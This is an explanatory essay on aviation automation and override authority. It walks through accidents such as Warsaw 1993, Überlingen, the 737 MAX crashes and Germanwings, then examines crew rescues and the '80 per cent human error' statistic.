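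There is a good argument for training operators in diagnosis, but less direct evidence that it works. The 747 experiment shows which skills fade, but not which exercises restore them. Such training is also hard to justify to whoever pays for it. Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automation might require the most spending on training, because it rarely needs a person and its operators therefore learn almost nothing from an ordinary day's work.

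## Accidents and rules when computer and crew disagree, 1993 to 2019

A supervisor who notices trouble can correct it only if the controls allow it. Designers and regulators usually decide years before a flight whether the computer or the crew will prevail if their actions conflict. Their choices have varied between systems, and some have contributed to fatal accidents.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Besides wheel brakes, the A320 has spoilers and thrust reversers to slow it down on a runway. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards.

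Both devices can be deadly in the air. In May 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent such accidents, the A320's computers blocked the spoilers and reversers until sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions:

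| Device | What the computers required |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing gear legs, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | A load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main legs |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning faster than 80 per cent of a reference speed that a computer calculated |

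An ordinary landing meets these conditions almost at once. At Warsaw, the control tower reported a wind that would have given the aircraft a headwind of about 9 knots and a crosswind of about 10 knots from the right. Other pilots had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew flew faster than usual. They also banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind. But a weather front was passing over the airport, and the wind had changed direction. The flight recorder shows a tailwind of 18 knots at the start of the touchdown, above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots.

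The right wheels touched 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft was so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, and the left leg did not register a landing for another nine seconds. The wheel-speed condition was not met during that time either. The runway was under water, three of the four main tyres were badly worn, and the tyres probably aquaplaned, or slid on the water, from the beginning. The pilot pressed the brakes straight after the first touch, felt no braking, and asked the other pilot for help.

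By the time the left leg registered, only 1,275 metres of runway remained. The spoilers took two more seconds to open fully, the wheel brakes about four to start working and the reversers five to reach full power. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One pilot and one passenger died.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. An aircraft travelling at speed *v* with a steady deceleration *a* stops in a distance of

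v² / 2a

The A320 first touched down at about 87 metres per second, and once the devices worked it slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared. Had it slowed at that rate from touchdown, it would have needed about 1,800 metres and stopped some 200 metres before the end of the runway. That margin is thin, and the same formula, applied to the actual landing, gives an overrun about 100 metres shorter than the investigators calculated. The blocked devices probably caused the overrun, but only because the crew had already used up most of the runway's safety margin.

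The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, with the design of the aircraft and gaps in its manual as contributing factors. The aircraft descended through 50 feet at nearly 160 knots, although the manual's basic speed for its weight was 130, and the pilot kept engine power on until it was six feet above the runway. The crew had switched off the weather radar and took no notice of a cockpit display that showed the tailwind. They could still have abandoned the landing after the aircraft first touched the runway. The manual let pilots add up to 20 knots for wind shear but did not explain how much more runway they would then need.

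The crew wrongly believed that both landing gear legs were on the ground, but they were right that it was time to slow down. They could not overrule the computers, because the A320 had no emergency override. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw asked Airbus to study one. A complete override would have brought back the danger of a reverser opening in flight. A narrower one might have used other evidence, such as the radio altimeter reading, which had been zero almost continuously since the right wheels touched. The designers had chosen sensible signs of a landing, but their specification did not cover a landing in which those signs came late.

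### Überlingen, 2002

At Warsaw the computers stopped the crew from doing something useful. Nine years later, a crew overrode a computer that was right.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first announces "traffic". If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots have to fly themselves. When both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

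On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic" in both cockpits |
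| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews start down |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS says "climb"; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
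| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode, which removed the visual warning of a conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone but could not get through.

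The controller's instruction was late, but it could have worked. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS's instructions would also have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and those two instructions happened to send both aircraft down. A crew deciding which instruction to follow therefore also needed to know what the other crew would do, and only TCAS had coordinated its instructions to the two aircraft.

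TCAS also had more recent information than the controller. The controller's screen updated every 12 seconds, so when the controller told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, it was already about 400 feet lower. The controller also said that the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left.

The Tupolev's captain had reason to be unsure whether to follow the controller or TCAS. The aircraft's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS advisories as recommendations, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. According to Albright (2012), American rules already gave TCAS priority, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not specify which took priority. Two Japanese airliners with 677 people on board had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001.

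Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. ICAO then changed its procedures to the same effect. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to climb, descend or turn until the conflict is over. The investigators' reason, quoted by FlightGlobal, was that the design of TCAS provides for "only one procedure" after an advisory. A crew that treats the advisory as optional disrupts the coordination between the two aircraft.

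The rule still depends on crews following it. In a later Swiss incident, one crew began to follow its advisory, then went back to the controller's instructions and came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another aircraft. Engineers have revised TCAS so that it can better detect when one aircraft moves the wrong way and can then reverse the instruction to the other.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

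The rule after Überlingen assumes that the computer's information is good. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a computer acted on one faulty sensor.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and if it grows too large, the wing stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked. If a sensor reported a high angle of attack while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS turned the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still reported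 a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high from take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew brought it up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people and bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346.

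In principle, the pilots could override MCAS by using two cutout switches to disconnect the motor it used. A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault the day before, and after several nose-down movements the captain disconnected the motor. The trouble returned almost immediately when the captain reconnected it, so the captain disconnected it again and the crew turned the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain could run this test safely because each step was easy to reverse.

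The Ethiopian crew used the switches too, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The switches disconnected both MCAS and the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser. From the recorder data, it appears that the crew turned the power back on, probably to use that control. Five seconds after two brief nose-up commands, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time. A switch that disabled only MCAS would have left the crew the electric control they needed.

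Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, but assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it at once. It therefore rated the danger as "major", which allows up to one failure in 100,000 flight hours. A rating of "catastrophic" would have imposed the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single failures. This assumption about pilots allowed a far less reliable design, including one that a single sensor could set off.

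Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement, so the test left out most of what made the real failure confusing. The pilots in the accidents also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and speed and height readings that differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses.

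Boeing also had evidence that pilots might be slow. According to CBS News, it assumed that a pilot would respond in about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". MCAS acted for about ten seconds at a time, so a pilot who reacted in four would stop it less than halfway, but one who took more than ten would face the full movement. Fortune (2020) quotes an email from the same year in which a Boeing employee wrote that "the reaction time was long".

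*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy and the FAA's weak oversight. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but the Indonesian investigators reached a similar view of the design. Bellamy (2019) reports that they also found a misaligned sensor and poor reporting and training of pilots, and listed 89 findings without naming one main cause. Boeing had removed references to MCAS from pilots' material, so the Lion Air crew had to override a system they had no reason to know about.

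The revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle rises and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

### Limits a pilot cannot exceed and limits a pilot can push through

MCAS was a small addition to an aircraft that pilots otherwise flew in the traditional way. Airbus and Boeing also make aircraft with computers between the pilot's controls and the wings, and they have had to decide what the computer should do when a pilot's command is dangerous.

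Airbus chose hard limits for the A320. In normal operation, its computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, raising the nose beyond 30 degrees, stalling the wing or pulling more than 2.5 g, a load of two and a half times the aircraft's weight. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees or slows towards a stall, the controls become much heavier, but the pilot can still exceed the limits by applying enough force.

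Hard limits help most when the pilot has no time to fly precisely. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can immediately pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will produce nearly the steepest climb the wing allows. In an aircraft without hard limits, the pilot has to approach the stall by feel and may pull too little or too much.

Supporters of soft limits often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985. The recovery subjected the aircraft to about 5 g, twice the load it was designed for. This bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. If a computer had limited the crew to 2.5 g, they might not have had enough height to pull out. However, the fall began when the crew let the aircraft roll over while they dealt with a failed engine, and a hard limit on bank angle might have prevented it.

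Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at about the same reading. Because those two agreed, the computers rejected the third and lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain levelled it by holding the stick well back. Comparing sensors would have helped on the 737 MAX, but it does not help when ice blocks two of three sensors at similar readings.

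Accident rates have not settled the argument. Both kinds of aircraft are very safe, and their limits matter only on the rare flights that reach them. The aircraft also differ in so many other ways that nobody can isolate the effect of the limits.

### Automatic recovery on the F-16

A computer can also leave the pilot in control until there is almost no time left to avoid a crash. The US Air Force began fitting such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, to its F-16 fighters in 2014. Flying a working aircraft into the ground had caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilots' deaths. Some of these pilots had lost track of where the ground was, and others had blacked out in hard turns.

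The system continually predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain and works out the last moment it could still pull up safely. If the pilot has done nothing by then, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and hands back control. The designers aimed to wait until a conscious pilot would have acted, about a second and a half before it would be too late. Pilots can cancel a recovery, but those flying low on purpose should rarely need to.

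By mid-2019 the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft. In 2016, a student in Arizona blacked out in a turn and the aircraft dived at high speed while an instructor shouted over the radio. The system pulled it up before the student had fully recovered. Lockheed Martin benefits from a high count, and nobody can be certain that all seven aircraft would have crashed. But there is little doubt that an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would crash, and the system acts so late that few of the pilots it saves would have recovered without it.

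The same approach would be harder to use on an airliner. The height lost in pulling out of a dive is roughly

v² (1 − cos γ) / g(n − 1)

where *v* is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load in g. At 250 metres per second in a 20-degree dive, a fighter pulling 5 g loses about 95 metres. An airliner limited to 2.5 g loses about 255. It also rolls upright more slowly. Its computer would therefore have to step in much earlier, at heights where a crew may be flying a normal approach into a mountain valley.

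### Germanwings, 2015

The F-16 system's designers let the pilot cancel it because they assumed that a conscious pilot wants to live. On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door, then changed the autopilot's target height from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The autopilot flew a steady descent for about ten minutes, until the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died.

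The descent triggered none of the A320's hard limits, because the plane was flying at normal speed with its wings level. A warning system detected the mountain and sounded a "pull up" warning to the co-pilot, but it could not control the plane.

The captain knew that something was wrong and had several minutes to correct it, but could not get into the cockpit. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines had fitted cockpit doors that a person inside could keep locked even against a crew member with the emergency code. The designers had assumed that any attacker would be outside, but in November 2013 the captain of a LAM Mozambique flight had already locked the co-pilot out and flown the aircraft into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people.

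An automatic pull-up that pilots could not switch off would probably have saved the Germanwings passengers. But pilots on every other flight would also be unable to override it, even when its map or position was wrong. A pull-up with an off switch would already prevent most accidental collisions with the ground, so removing the switch would mainly prevent deliberate crashes. If pilots deliberately crash one airliner in every 100 million flights, which is only a rough guess, removing the switch would make flying safer only if false pull-ups that the crew could no longer cancel caused fewer than one crash in 100 million flights. Engineers can design for such a figure but cannot confirm it by testing, and their estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for the 737 MAX.

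EASA chose a simpler remedy, recommending within days that two people be in the cockpit at all times so that someone could at least open the door. It later let airlines decide whether they needed the rule, and some dropped it.

### Deciding who should prevail

These cases differ in who knew more, how much time was left and whether a wrong override could be undone:

| Case | Better information | Time left | Could a wrong override be undone? |
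|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Crew, about the need to slow down | Seconds | Not if a reverser opened in flight |
| Überlingen | TCAS | 36 seconds | Only in the first part of the descent |
| 737 MAX | Crew, once they had found the cause | Minutes, if they kept countering MCAS | Yes, until the aircraft was too far out of balance |
| F-16 with an unconscious pilot | Computer | One or two seconds | Yes, if the system pulled up needlessly with height to spare |
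| Germanwings | Captain outside the door | About ten minutes | Yes, for most of the descent |

The F-16 is a clear case for letting the computer decide. It can locate the ground, nobody else can act in time, and a needless pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds of flying. Überlingen is nearly as clear, because neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height by eye at night, and every second of discussion made the collision harder to avoid.

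Speed alone is a poor reason to give a computer final authority. MCAS could act faster than any pilot, but that didn't help when its information was false. The 737 MAX's revised software is a better model for systems that must act quickly on sensors that may fail. It acts once, by a limited amount, and the crew can always undo its action.

An override can be made harder to use when there is plenty of time and waiting is safe. On 9 February 2016 a railway dispatcher near Bad Aibling in Germany overrode a system that was keeping a delayed train off a stretch of single track. Another train was coming the other way, and at least 11 people died in the collision. Holding the train would have delayed it a few more minutes, so the railway could have required the dispatcher to get a second person's agreement first. An A320 crew with 1,275 metres of wet runway left would not have had time for that.

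## How crews rescue and lose flights, 2009 to 2019

Some accident reports are detailed enough to show whether a crew saved a flight that a computer alone would have lost, or the reverse. Statistics cover far more flights but seldom show what would have happened without the crew.

### The bent beams at Munich and Sydney

An aircraft taking off flies over the localizer, the transmitter that marks the runway's centreline, and for a few seconds its metal body can bend the beam that the autopilot of a landing aircraft is following. In thick fog, controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to prevent this, but the rules do not require that spacing in better weather.

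On 3 November 2011 a Boeing 777 with 162 people on board approached Munich under cloud 300 feet above the ground, with visibility of two kilometres. The captain chose an automatic landing, which the airline's manual recommended in such weather, but did not tell the controller. Morning fog had delayed departures, and the controller was fitting them in as tightly as the rules allowed. A smaller jet took off just ahead of the 777. It had started partway along the runway and climbed slowly, so it was unusually low as it neared the localizer. The BFU reconstructed what followed from the flight recorder:

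| Seconds before (−) or after (+) first touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| −14 | At about 110 feet, the beam becomes irregular |
| −6 | At about 30 feet, the error starts to grow and the aircraft banks left |
| 0 | The left wheels touch; the captain calls for a go-around |
| +2 | The captain presses the right rudder pedal, without effect |
| +7 | The co-pilot presses it too; the aircraft leaves the runway at 123 knots |
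| +10 | The force on the pedals disconnects the autopilot |
| +12 | The aircraft is about 40 metres left of the centreline |
| +35 | It stops on the grass on the other side of the runway |

Nobody was hurt. No warning had sounded, because the aircraft's three receivers all picked up the same bent beam and their readings matched. The disturbance was too brief for the ground monitors to detect.

The crew knew the beam was unprotected. Their training manual told them to guard the controls and be ready to disconnect the autopilot. The captain had instead prepared for an automatic go-around, which starts when a pilot presses a button on the thrust levers. The captain reported pressing the button and getting no response. Sounds on the cockpit recording are consistent with this account but do not prove it. They place the press at the moment the left wheels touched down, and the 777 disables its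 automatic go-around once a main wheel is on the ground. The crew could still have flown a go-around by hand, but thought this more dangerous than staying on the ground. Meanwhile, the autopilot was still steering, and neither pilot pressed the disconnect switch.

The same feature of the 777 contributed to a worse accident in Dubai in 2016. FlightGlobal reports that an Emirates crew tried to go around after the wheels had touched the runway. The aircraft lifted off with its engines idling, sank back down and burned. Everyone on board survived, but a firefighter died.

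On 27 August 2015, a Boeing 787 was landing automatically at Sydney in clear weather when an Airbus A330 took off in front of the localizer. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Flight below lowest safe altitude involving Boeing 747, N416MC* (2017), a report on a later incident, describes the landing in one paragraph. The localizer beam became disturbed at about 100 feet, and the crew immediately disconnected the autopilot and landed. They had not told the controller about the automatic landing either, but they knew the beam might bend and were prepared to take over.

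The ATSB gives no timings for Sydney, but the aircraft at Munich took 14 seconds to touch down from 110 feet, so the Sydney crew probably had about 12 seconds left. The Munich crew noticed the problem at about 30 feet, when it had at most six seconds left.

The extra seconds may not have made the difference, because a Boeing 757 crew at Manchester in November 2004 had no more time than the Munich crew and still landed safely. The AAIB's *ILS interference with autoland, Boeing 757-3CQ, G-JMAA* (2006), a British investigation, reports that the aircraft rolled right at about 30 feet because a departing jet had disturbed the beam.

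| | Manchester 2004 | Munich 2011 | Sydney 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the runway | Lights visible from about 4 nautical miles | Cloud down to 300 feet | Clear |
| Did the crew know the beam was unprotected? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Height at which the crew noticed | About 30 feet | About 30 feet | About 100 feet |
| First action | Disconnected the autopilot | Tried to start an automatic go-around | Disconnected the autopilot |
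| Outcome | Landed by hand | Left the runway | Landed by hand |

The Manchester captain had also been thinking about a go-around, because the departing jet was slow to leave. Controllers had stopped protecting the beam a few minutes earlier but had not told the crew. This crew appeared less well prepared than the one at Munich, but it had a much longer view of the runway, which makes a small drift easier to recognise. It also began by taking control from the autopilot, which works whether or not the wheels have touched.

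Three landings are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and the disturbance may have been weaker at Manchester, where the recorded heading changed by less than two degrees. But the Munich airline drew a similar lesson and began training crews in simulators for a beam that bends below 50 feet and for go-arounds after touchdown.

All three crews dealt with an event the industry already knew about. The German air traffic service told the BFU that its controller would have held the smaller jet back if the 777's crew had mentioned the automatic landing. The BFU wanted such a message to become standard worldwide. In Australia, a pilot who announces an automatic landing is told whether the beam is protected.

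Sydney has since had several similar incidents involving the glide slope. In February 2017 a captain compared the two pilots' displays, saw that the signal had failed and told the co-pilot to disconnect the autopilot. In September 2025 a Boeing 767 was practising an automatic landing when two A380s taxied in front of the glide slope transmitter. ATSB (2026) found that the aircraft was about 1,000 feet below the correct path by the time the crew levelled it. An alarm had alerted air traffic control before the crew disconnected the autopilot. The crew prevented an accident, but they would not have needed to correct the aircraft's path if the beam had been better protected.

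### Two flights that crews lost

The Boeing 737 crew at Amsterdam in 2009 had more time to react and better clues than the crew at Munich. Their faulty left-hand radio altimeter read −8 feet, so the autothrottle cut the engines to idle as if for touchdown. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on the glide slope. The speed fell as a result.

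The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010) lists what the crew could have seen. The displays showed the word "RETARD", meaning the autothrottle was closing the throttles. At 750 feet, the speed dropped below the 144 knots the crew had selected. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed began to flash, and the artificial horizon showed the nose far too high. None of the three pilots reacted until the control column shook at 460 feet to warn of a stall. They had not watched the speed closely for about 24 seconds.

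All three pilots were busy. The first officer was flying to Amsterdam for the first time, the captain was teaching, and the third pilot, there to catch what the others missed, was passing messages to and from the cabin. They were still working through the landing checklist. Controllers had brought the aircraft in above the glide slope, so it had to descend and slow down to reach it. Engines normally idle during such a descent, which hid the fault at first.

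The crew could not have known that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter, because their manuals did not mention it. But the airline's rules required a go-around if the landing preparations were incomplete at 1,000 feet in poor visibility, as they were that day. If the crew had followed this rule, they would probably have escaped without finding the fault. A simple rule like this can protect a flight against events that no manual lists, as long as the crew obeys it even when nothing seems wrong.

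Even the stall warning came early enough for a recovery. The first officer immediately pushed the control column and throttles forward. Then the captain took over, which seems to have interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full power. By then the aircraft had stalled about 350 feet above the ground, too low to recover. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The rules had required practice in recovering from an approaching stall only when pilots first qualified on an aircraft type, so an experienced captain might not have practised it for years.

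Boeing had relied on pilots to catch this fault, and each time they did, it looked less dangerous than it was. In 2004 Boeing's safety reviewers considered two flights on which the autothrottle had cut the power too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. They decided this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. Two more Turkish Airlines crews had a similar fault shortly before the crash. They did not report it, because it had not recurred on the way home and nobody could reproduce it on the ground.

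The crew of Air France flight 447 had even more time. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its speed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected with a warning, and the flight computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall. The speed readings recovered within about a minute. If the pilot at the controls had kept the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the aircraft would probably have flown on safely. Instead the pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled, and fell into the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot had disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

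The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never seem to have recognised the stall. The warning later misled them by stopping when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the reading, and starting again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. A pilot trying to silence the alarm would have learned to raise the nose instead.

At Amsterdam the automation kept working with a false reading and gave no clear sign of trouble, whereas over the Atlantic it stopped at once and alerted the crew. The second design is usually better because the crew at least know that they are in control. But it helps only if they can then work out what the aircraft is doing. In the Boeing 747 simulator experiment, that was the skill airline pilots had most trouble maintaining.

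### Two flights that crews saved

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Three and a half minutes later the captain landed it on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously hurt.

The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their time. It called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, and the aircraft never flew faster than 214. The instructions for landing on water came in the third part of the checklist, and the crew did not have time to finish the first.

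About ten seconds after the birds struck, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. The captain did this without waiting for the checklist, which mentioned the unit only after several attempts to restart the main engines. The extra power kept the flight computers fully working, including their protection against stalling. That protection was active for the last 150 feet of the descent to the river, where the captain had chosen to land. In the final seconds, the computers helped to prevent a stall by reducing the effect of the captain's pull on the stick.

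The NTSB had pilots use a simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. The pilots knew the engines would fail, and in 15 usable runs they immediately turned back or headed for another nearby airport. They landed safely in eight of those runs. In one further run, the NTSB added a 35-second delay to account for the time the crew needed to understand the situation and choose what to do, and the pilot did not reach the runway.

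One run is weak evidence by itself, but data from the actual flight make the result believable. In the 40 seconds after its highest point, the aircraft dropped from about 3,060 feet to 1,650. The captain told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", with nowhere else to land if the aircraft fell short.

Even pilots who turned back immediately in the trials failed in seven of 15 runs, and a failure over New York could have killed people on the ground as well. People sometimes use the trials to argue that the captain should have turned back, or that a computer could have. A computer could work out the gliding distance almost instantly and might save most of the 35 seconds, but it would also have needed to consider landing on the river. No airliner flying in 2009 had an autopilot that could consider that option, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a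 crew saving an aircraft that its computers would have lost.

The same trials showed that regulators had made another unrealistic assumption about pilots. They had approved the A320 for landing on water on the basis that it would touch down at an angle of about half a degree. In 11 of 12 usable attempts, pilots came down at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. The exception was an Airbus test pilot who used a special technique. The captain on the Hudson touched down at 3.4 degrees, and the impact damaged the rear of the aircraft. It was also lucky that the aircraft carried life rafts its route did not require and that the first ferry arrived within four minutes.

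The Qantas crew who saved an Airbus A380 on 4 November 2010 had far more time. Minutes after flight 32 left Singapore with 469 people on board, a disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments punctured a fuel tank and cut wiring in the wing. The aircraft could still fly, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the faults that its computers listed. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit because one was checking the captain and another was supervising the checker.

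The computers also recommended actions, some of which made no sense on a damaged aircraft. They recommended moving fuel between tanks, but the crew decided against it because they could not tell whether the tanks and pipes were intact. The crew had to interpret the messages, which were correct responses to the readings but whose designers had assumed an undamaged wing. Before landing, the crew tested how the aircraft handled and calculated that it would stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. The aircraft stopped on the runway, and nobody was hurt.

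It is less clear here than in the Hudson landing how much the outcome depended on people. A computer might have landed the A380 by ignoring the fuel messages, or it might have followed them and made the aircraft harder to control. The crew also had advantages that most crews lack. Two pilots would have taken longer to work through the same list of faults, and if there had been a fire on board, they might not have had 50 minutes.

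### What it means that human error causes most accidents

A common estimate is that human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents. In the NASA study *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) warn that people have used this figure to justify giving pilots less to do, or removing them. The study cites Uber, which in 2016 named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that air taxis should fly themselves as soon as possible.

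Even if 80 per cent of accidents involve human error, that does not show that flying would be safer without crews. Suppose that 100 flights each develop a fault that would destroy an aircraft with no pilot. The crews save 95, mishandle four and can do nothing about the last. Investigators will find human error in four of the five accidents, or 80 per cent, but without crews there would have been 100 accidents.

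Suppose instead that no flight has a fault the crew could fix. Crews wreck four sound aircraft, and a fifth crashes for reasons beyond anyone's control. The figure is again 80 per cent, but removing the crews would prevent four of the five accidents. The percentage is the same in both cases because accident files leave out the flights that crews saved.

The share of accidents attributed to human error can also rise without pilots getting worse. If engineers eliminated the one accident that no crew could prevent, human error would account for all the remaining accidents. A high share may therefore partly reflect reliable machinery.

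Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to one from the Second World War, when engineers wanted to add armour to bombers where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the other places, because aircraft hit there had not come back. For airliners, the missing evidence is from flights that end safely. Pilots and air traffic controllers told the NASA team that they saw adapting to small problems as part of the job, not something to report.

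"Human error" is also a loose category. Investigators could blame the Amsterdam crash on three pilots who failed to watch the speed, or on an altimeter fault that Boeing knew about. When many people make the same mistake, the design is a likely cause. Endsley (2019), in evidence to the US Congress for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, described a study that recreated an accident involving automation, in which 10 of 12 pilots repeated the mistake.

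Investigators who look for a broken rule after a crash will usually find one. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, which found that only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published path and heights for their arrival. Nobody knows how many of the others had a good reason, such as avoiding a storm. But if nearly nine in ten flights deviate from a procedure and land safely, the same deviation on a flight that crashed may not have contributed to the crash.

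The 80 per cent figure supports the narrower claim that people's mistakes are present in most accidents and are worth a good deal of effort to prevent. To show that flying would be safer without pilots, one would also need to know how many flights pilots save.

### What 157,000 rescues per accident means

Holbrook and colleagues made the best-known attempt to count the flights pilots save. They used a figure from the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. The group, drawn from the US aviation industry and the FAA, studied how crews manage an aircraft's path with modern automation. Its figure comes from audits in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights.

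A summary of the study's report, *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, also lists worries that pilots were losing knowledge and skill. *Automation Vulnerabilities* (Rosenkrans, 2014) describes the study's finding that crews routinely handle difficult tasks, but that the most demanding situations, such as a controller suddenly changing the planned route, still add a lot to their workload.

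Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, combine the 20 and 80 per cent figures with Boeing's worldwide count of jet flights. From 2007 to 2016 there were about 244 million departures and 388 accidents. The calculation is then:

Flights on which pilots managed a malfunction: 0.20 × 244 million ≈ 48.8 million

Accidents involving human error: 0.80 × 388 ≈ 310

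48.8 million ÷ 310 ≈ 157,000

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the North American pilots' union ALPA, presents the result as more than 157,000 interventions that kept flights safe for each accident that human error contributed to. The arithmetic is correct, though the union has an interest in reporting a large number.

The ratio counts every malfunction a crew managed as an intervention that kept the flight safe, whether the crew landed on a river or reset a minor computer. Most malfunctions on ordinary flights must be closer to the computer reset, so probably very few of the flights in the 20 per cent would have crashed with nobody at the controls.

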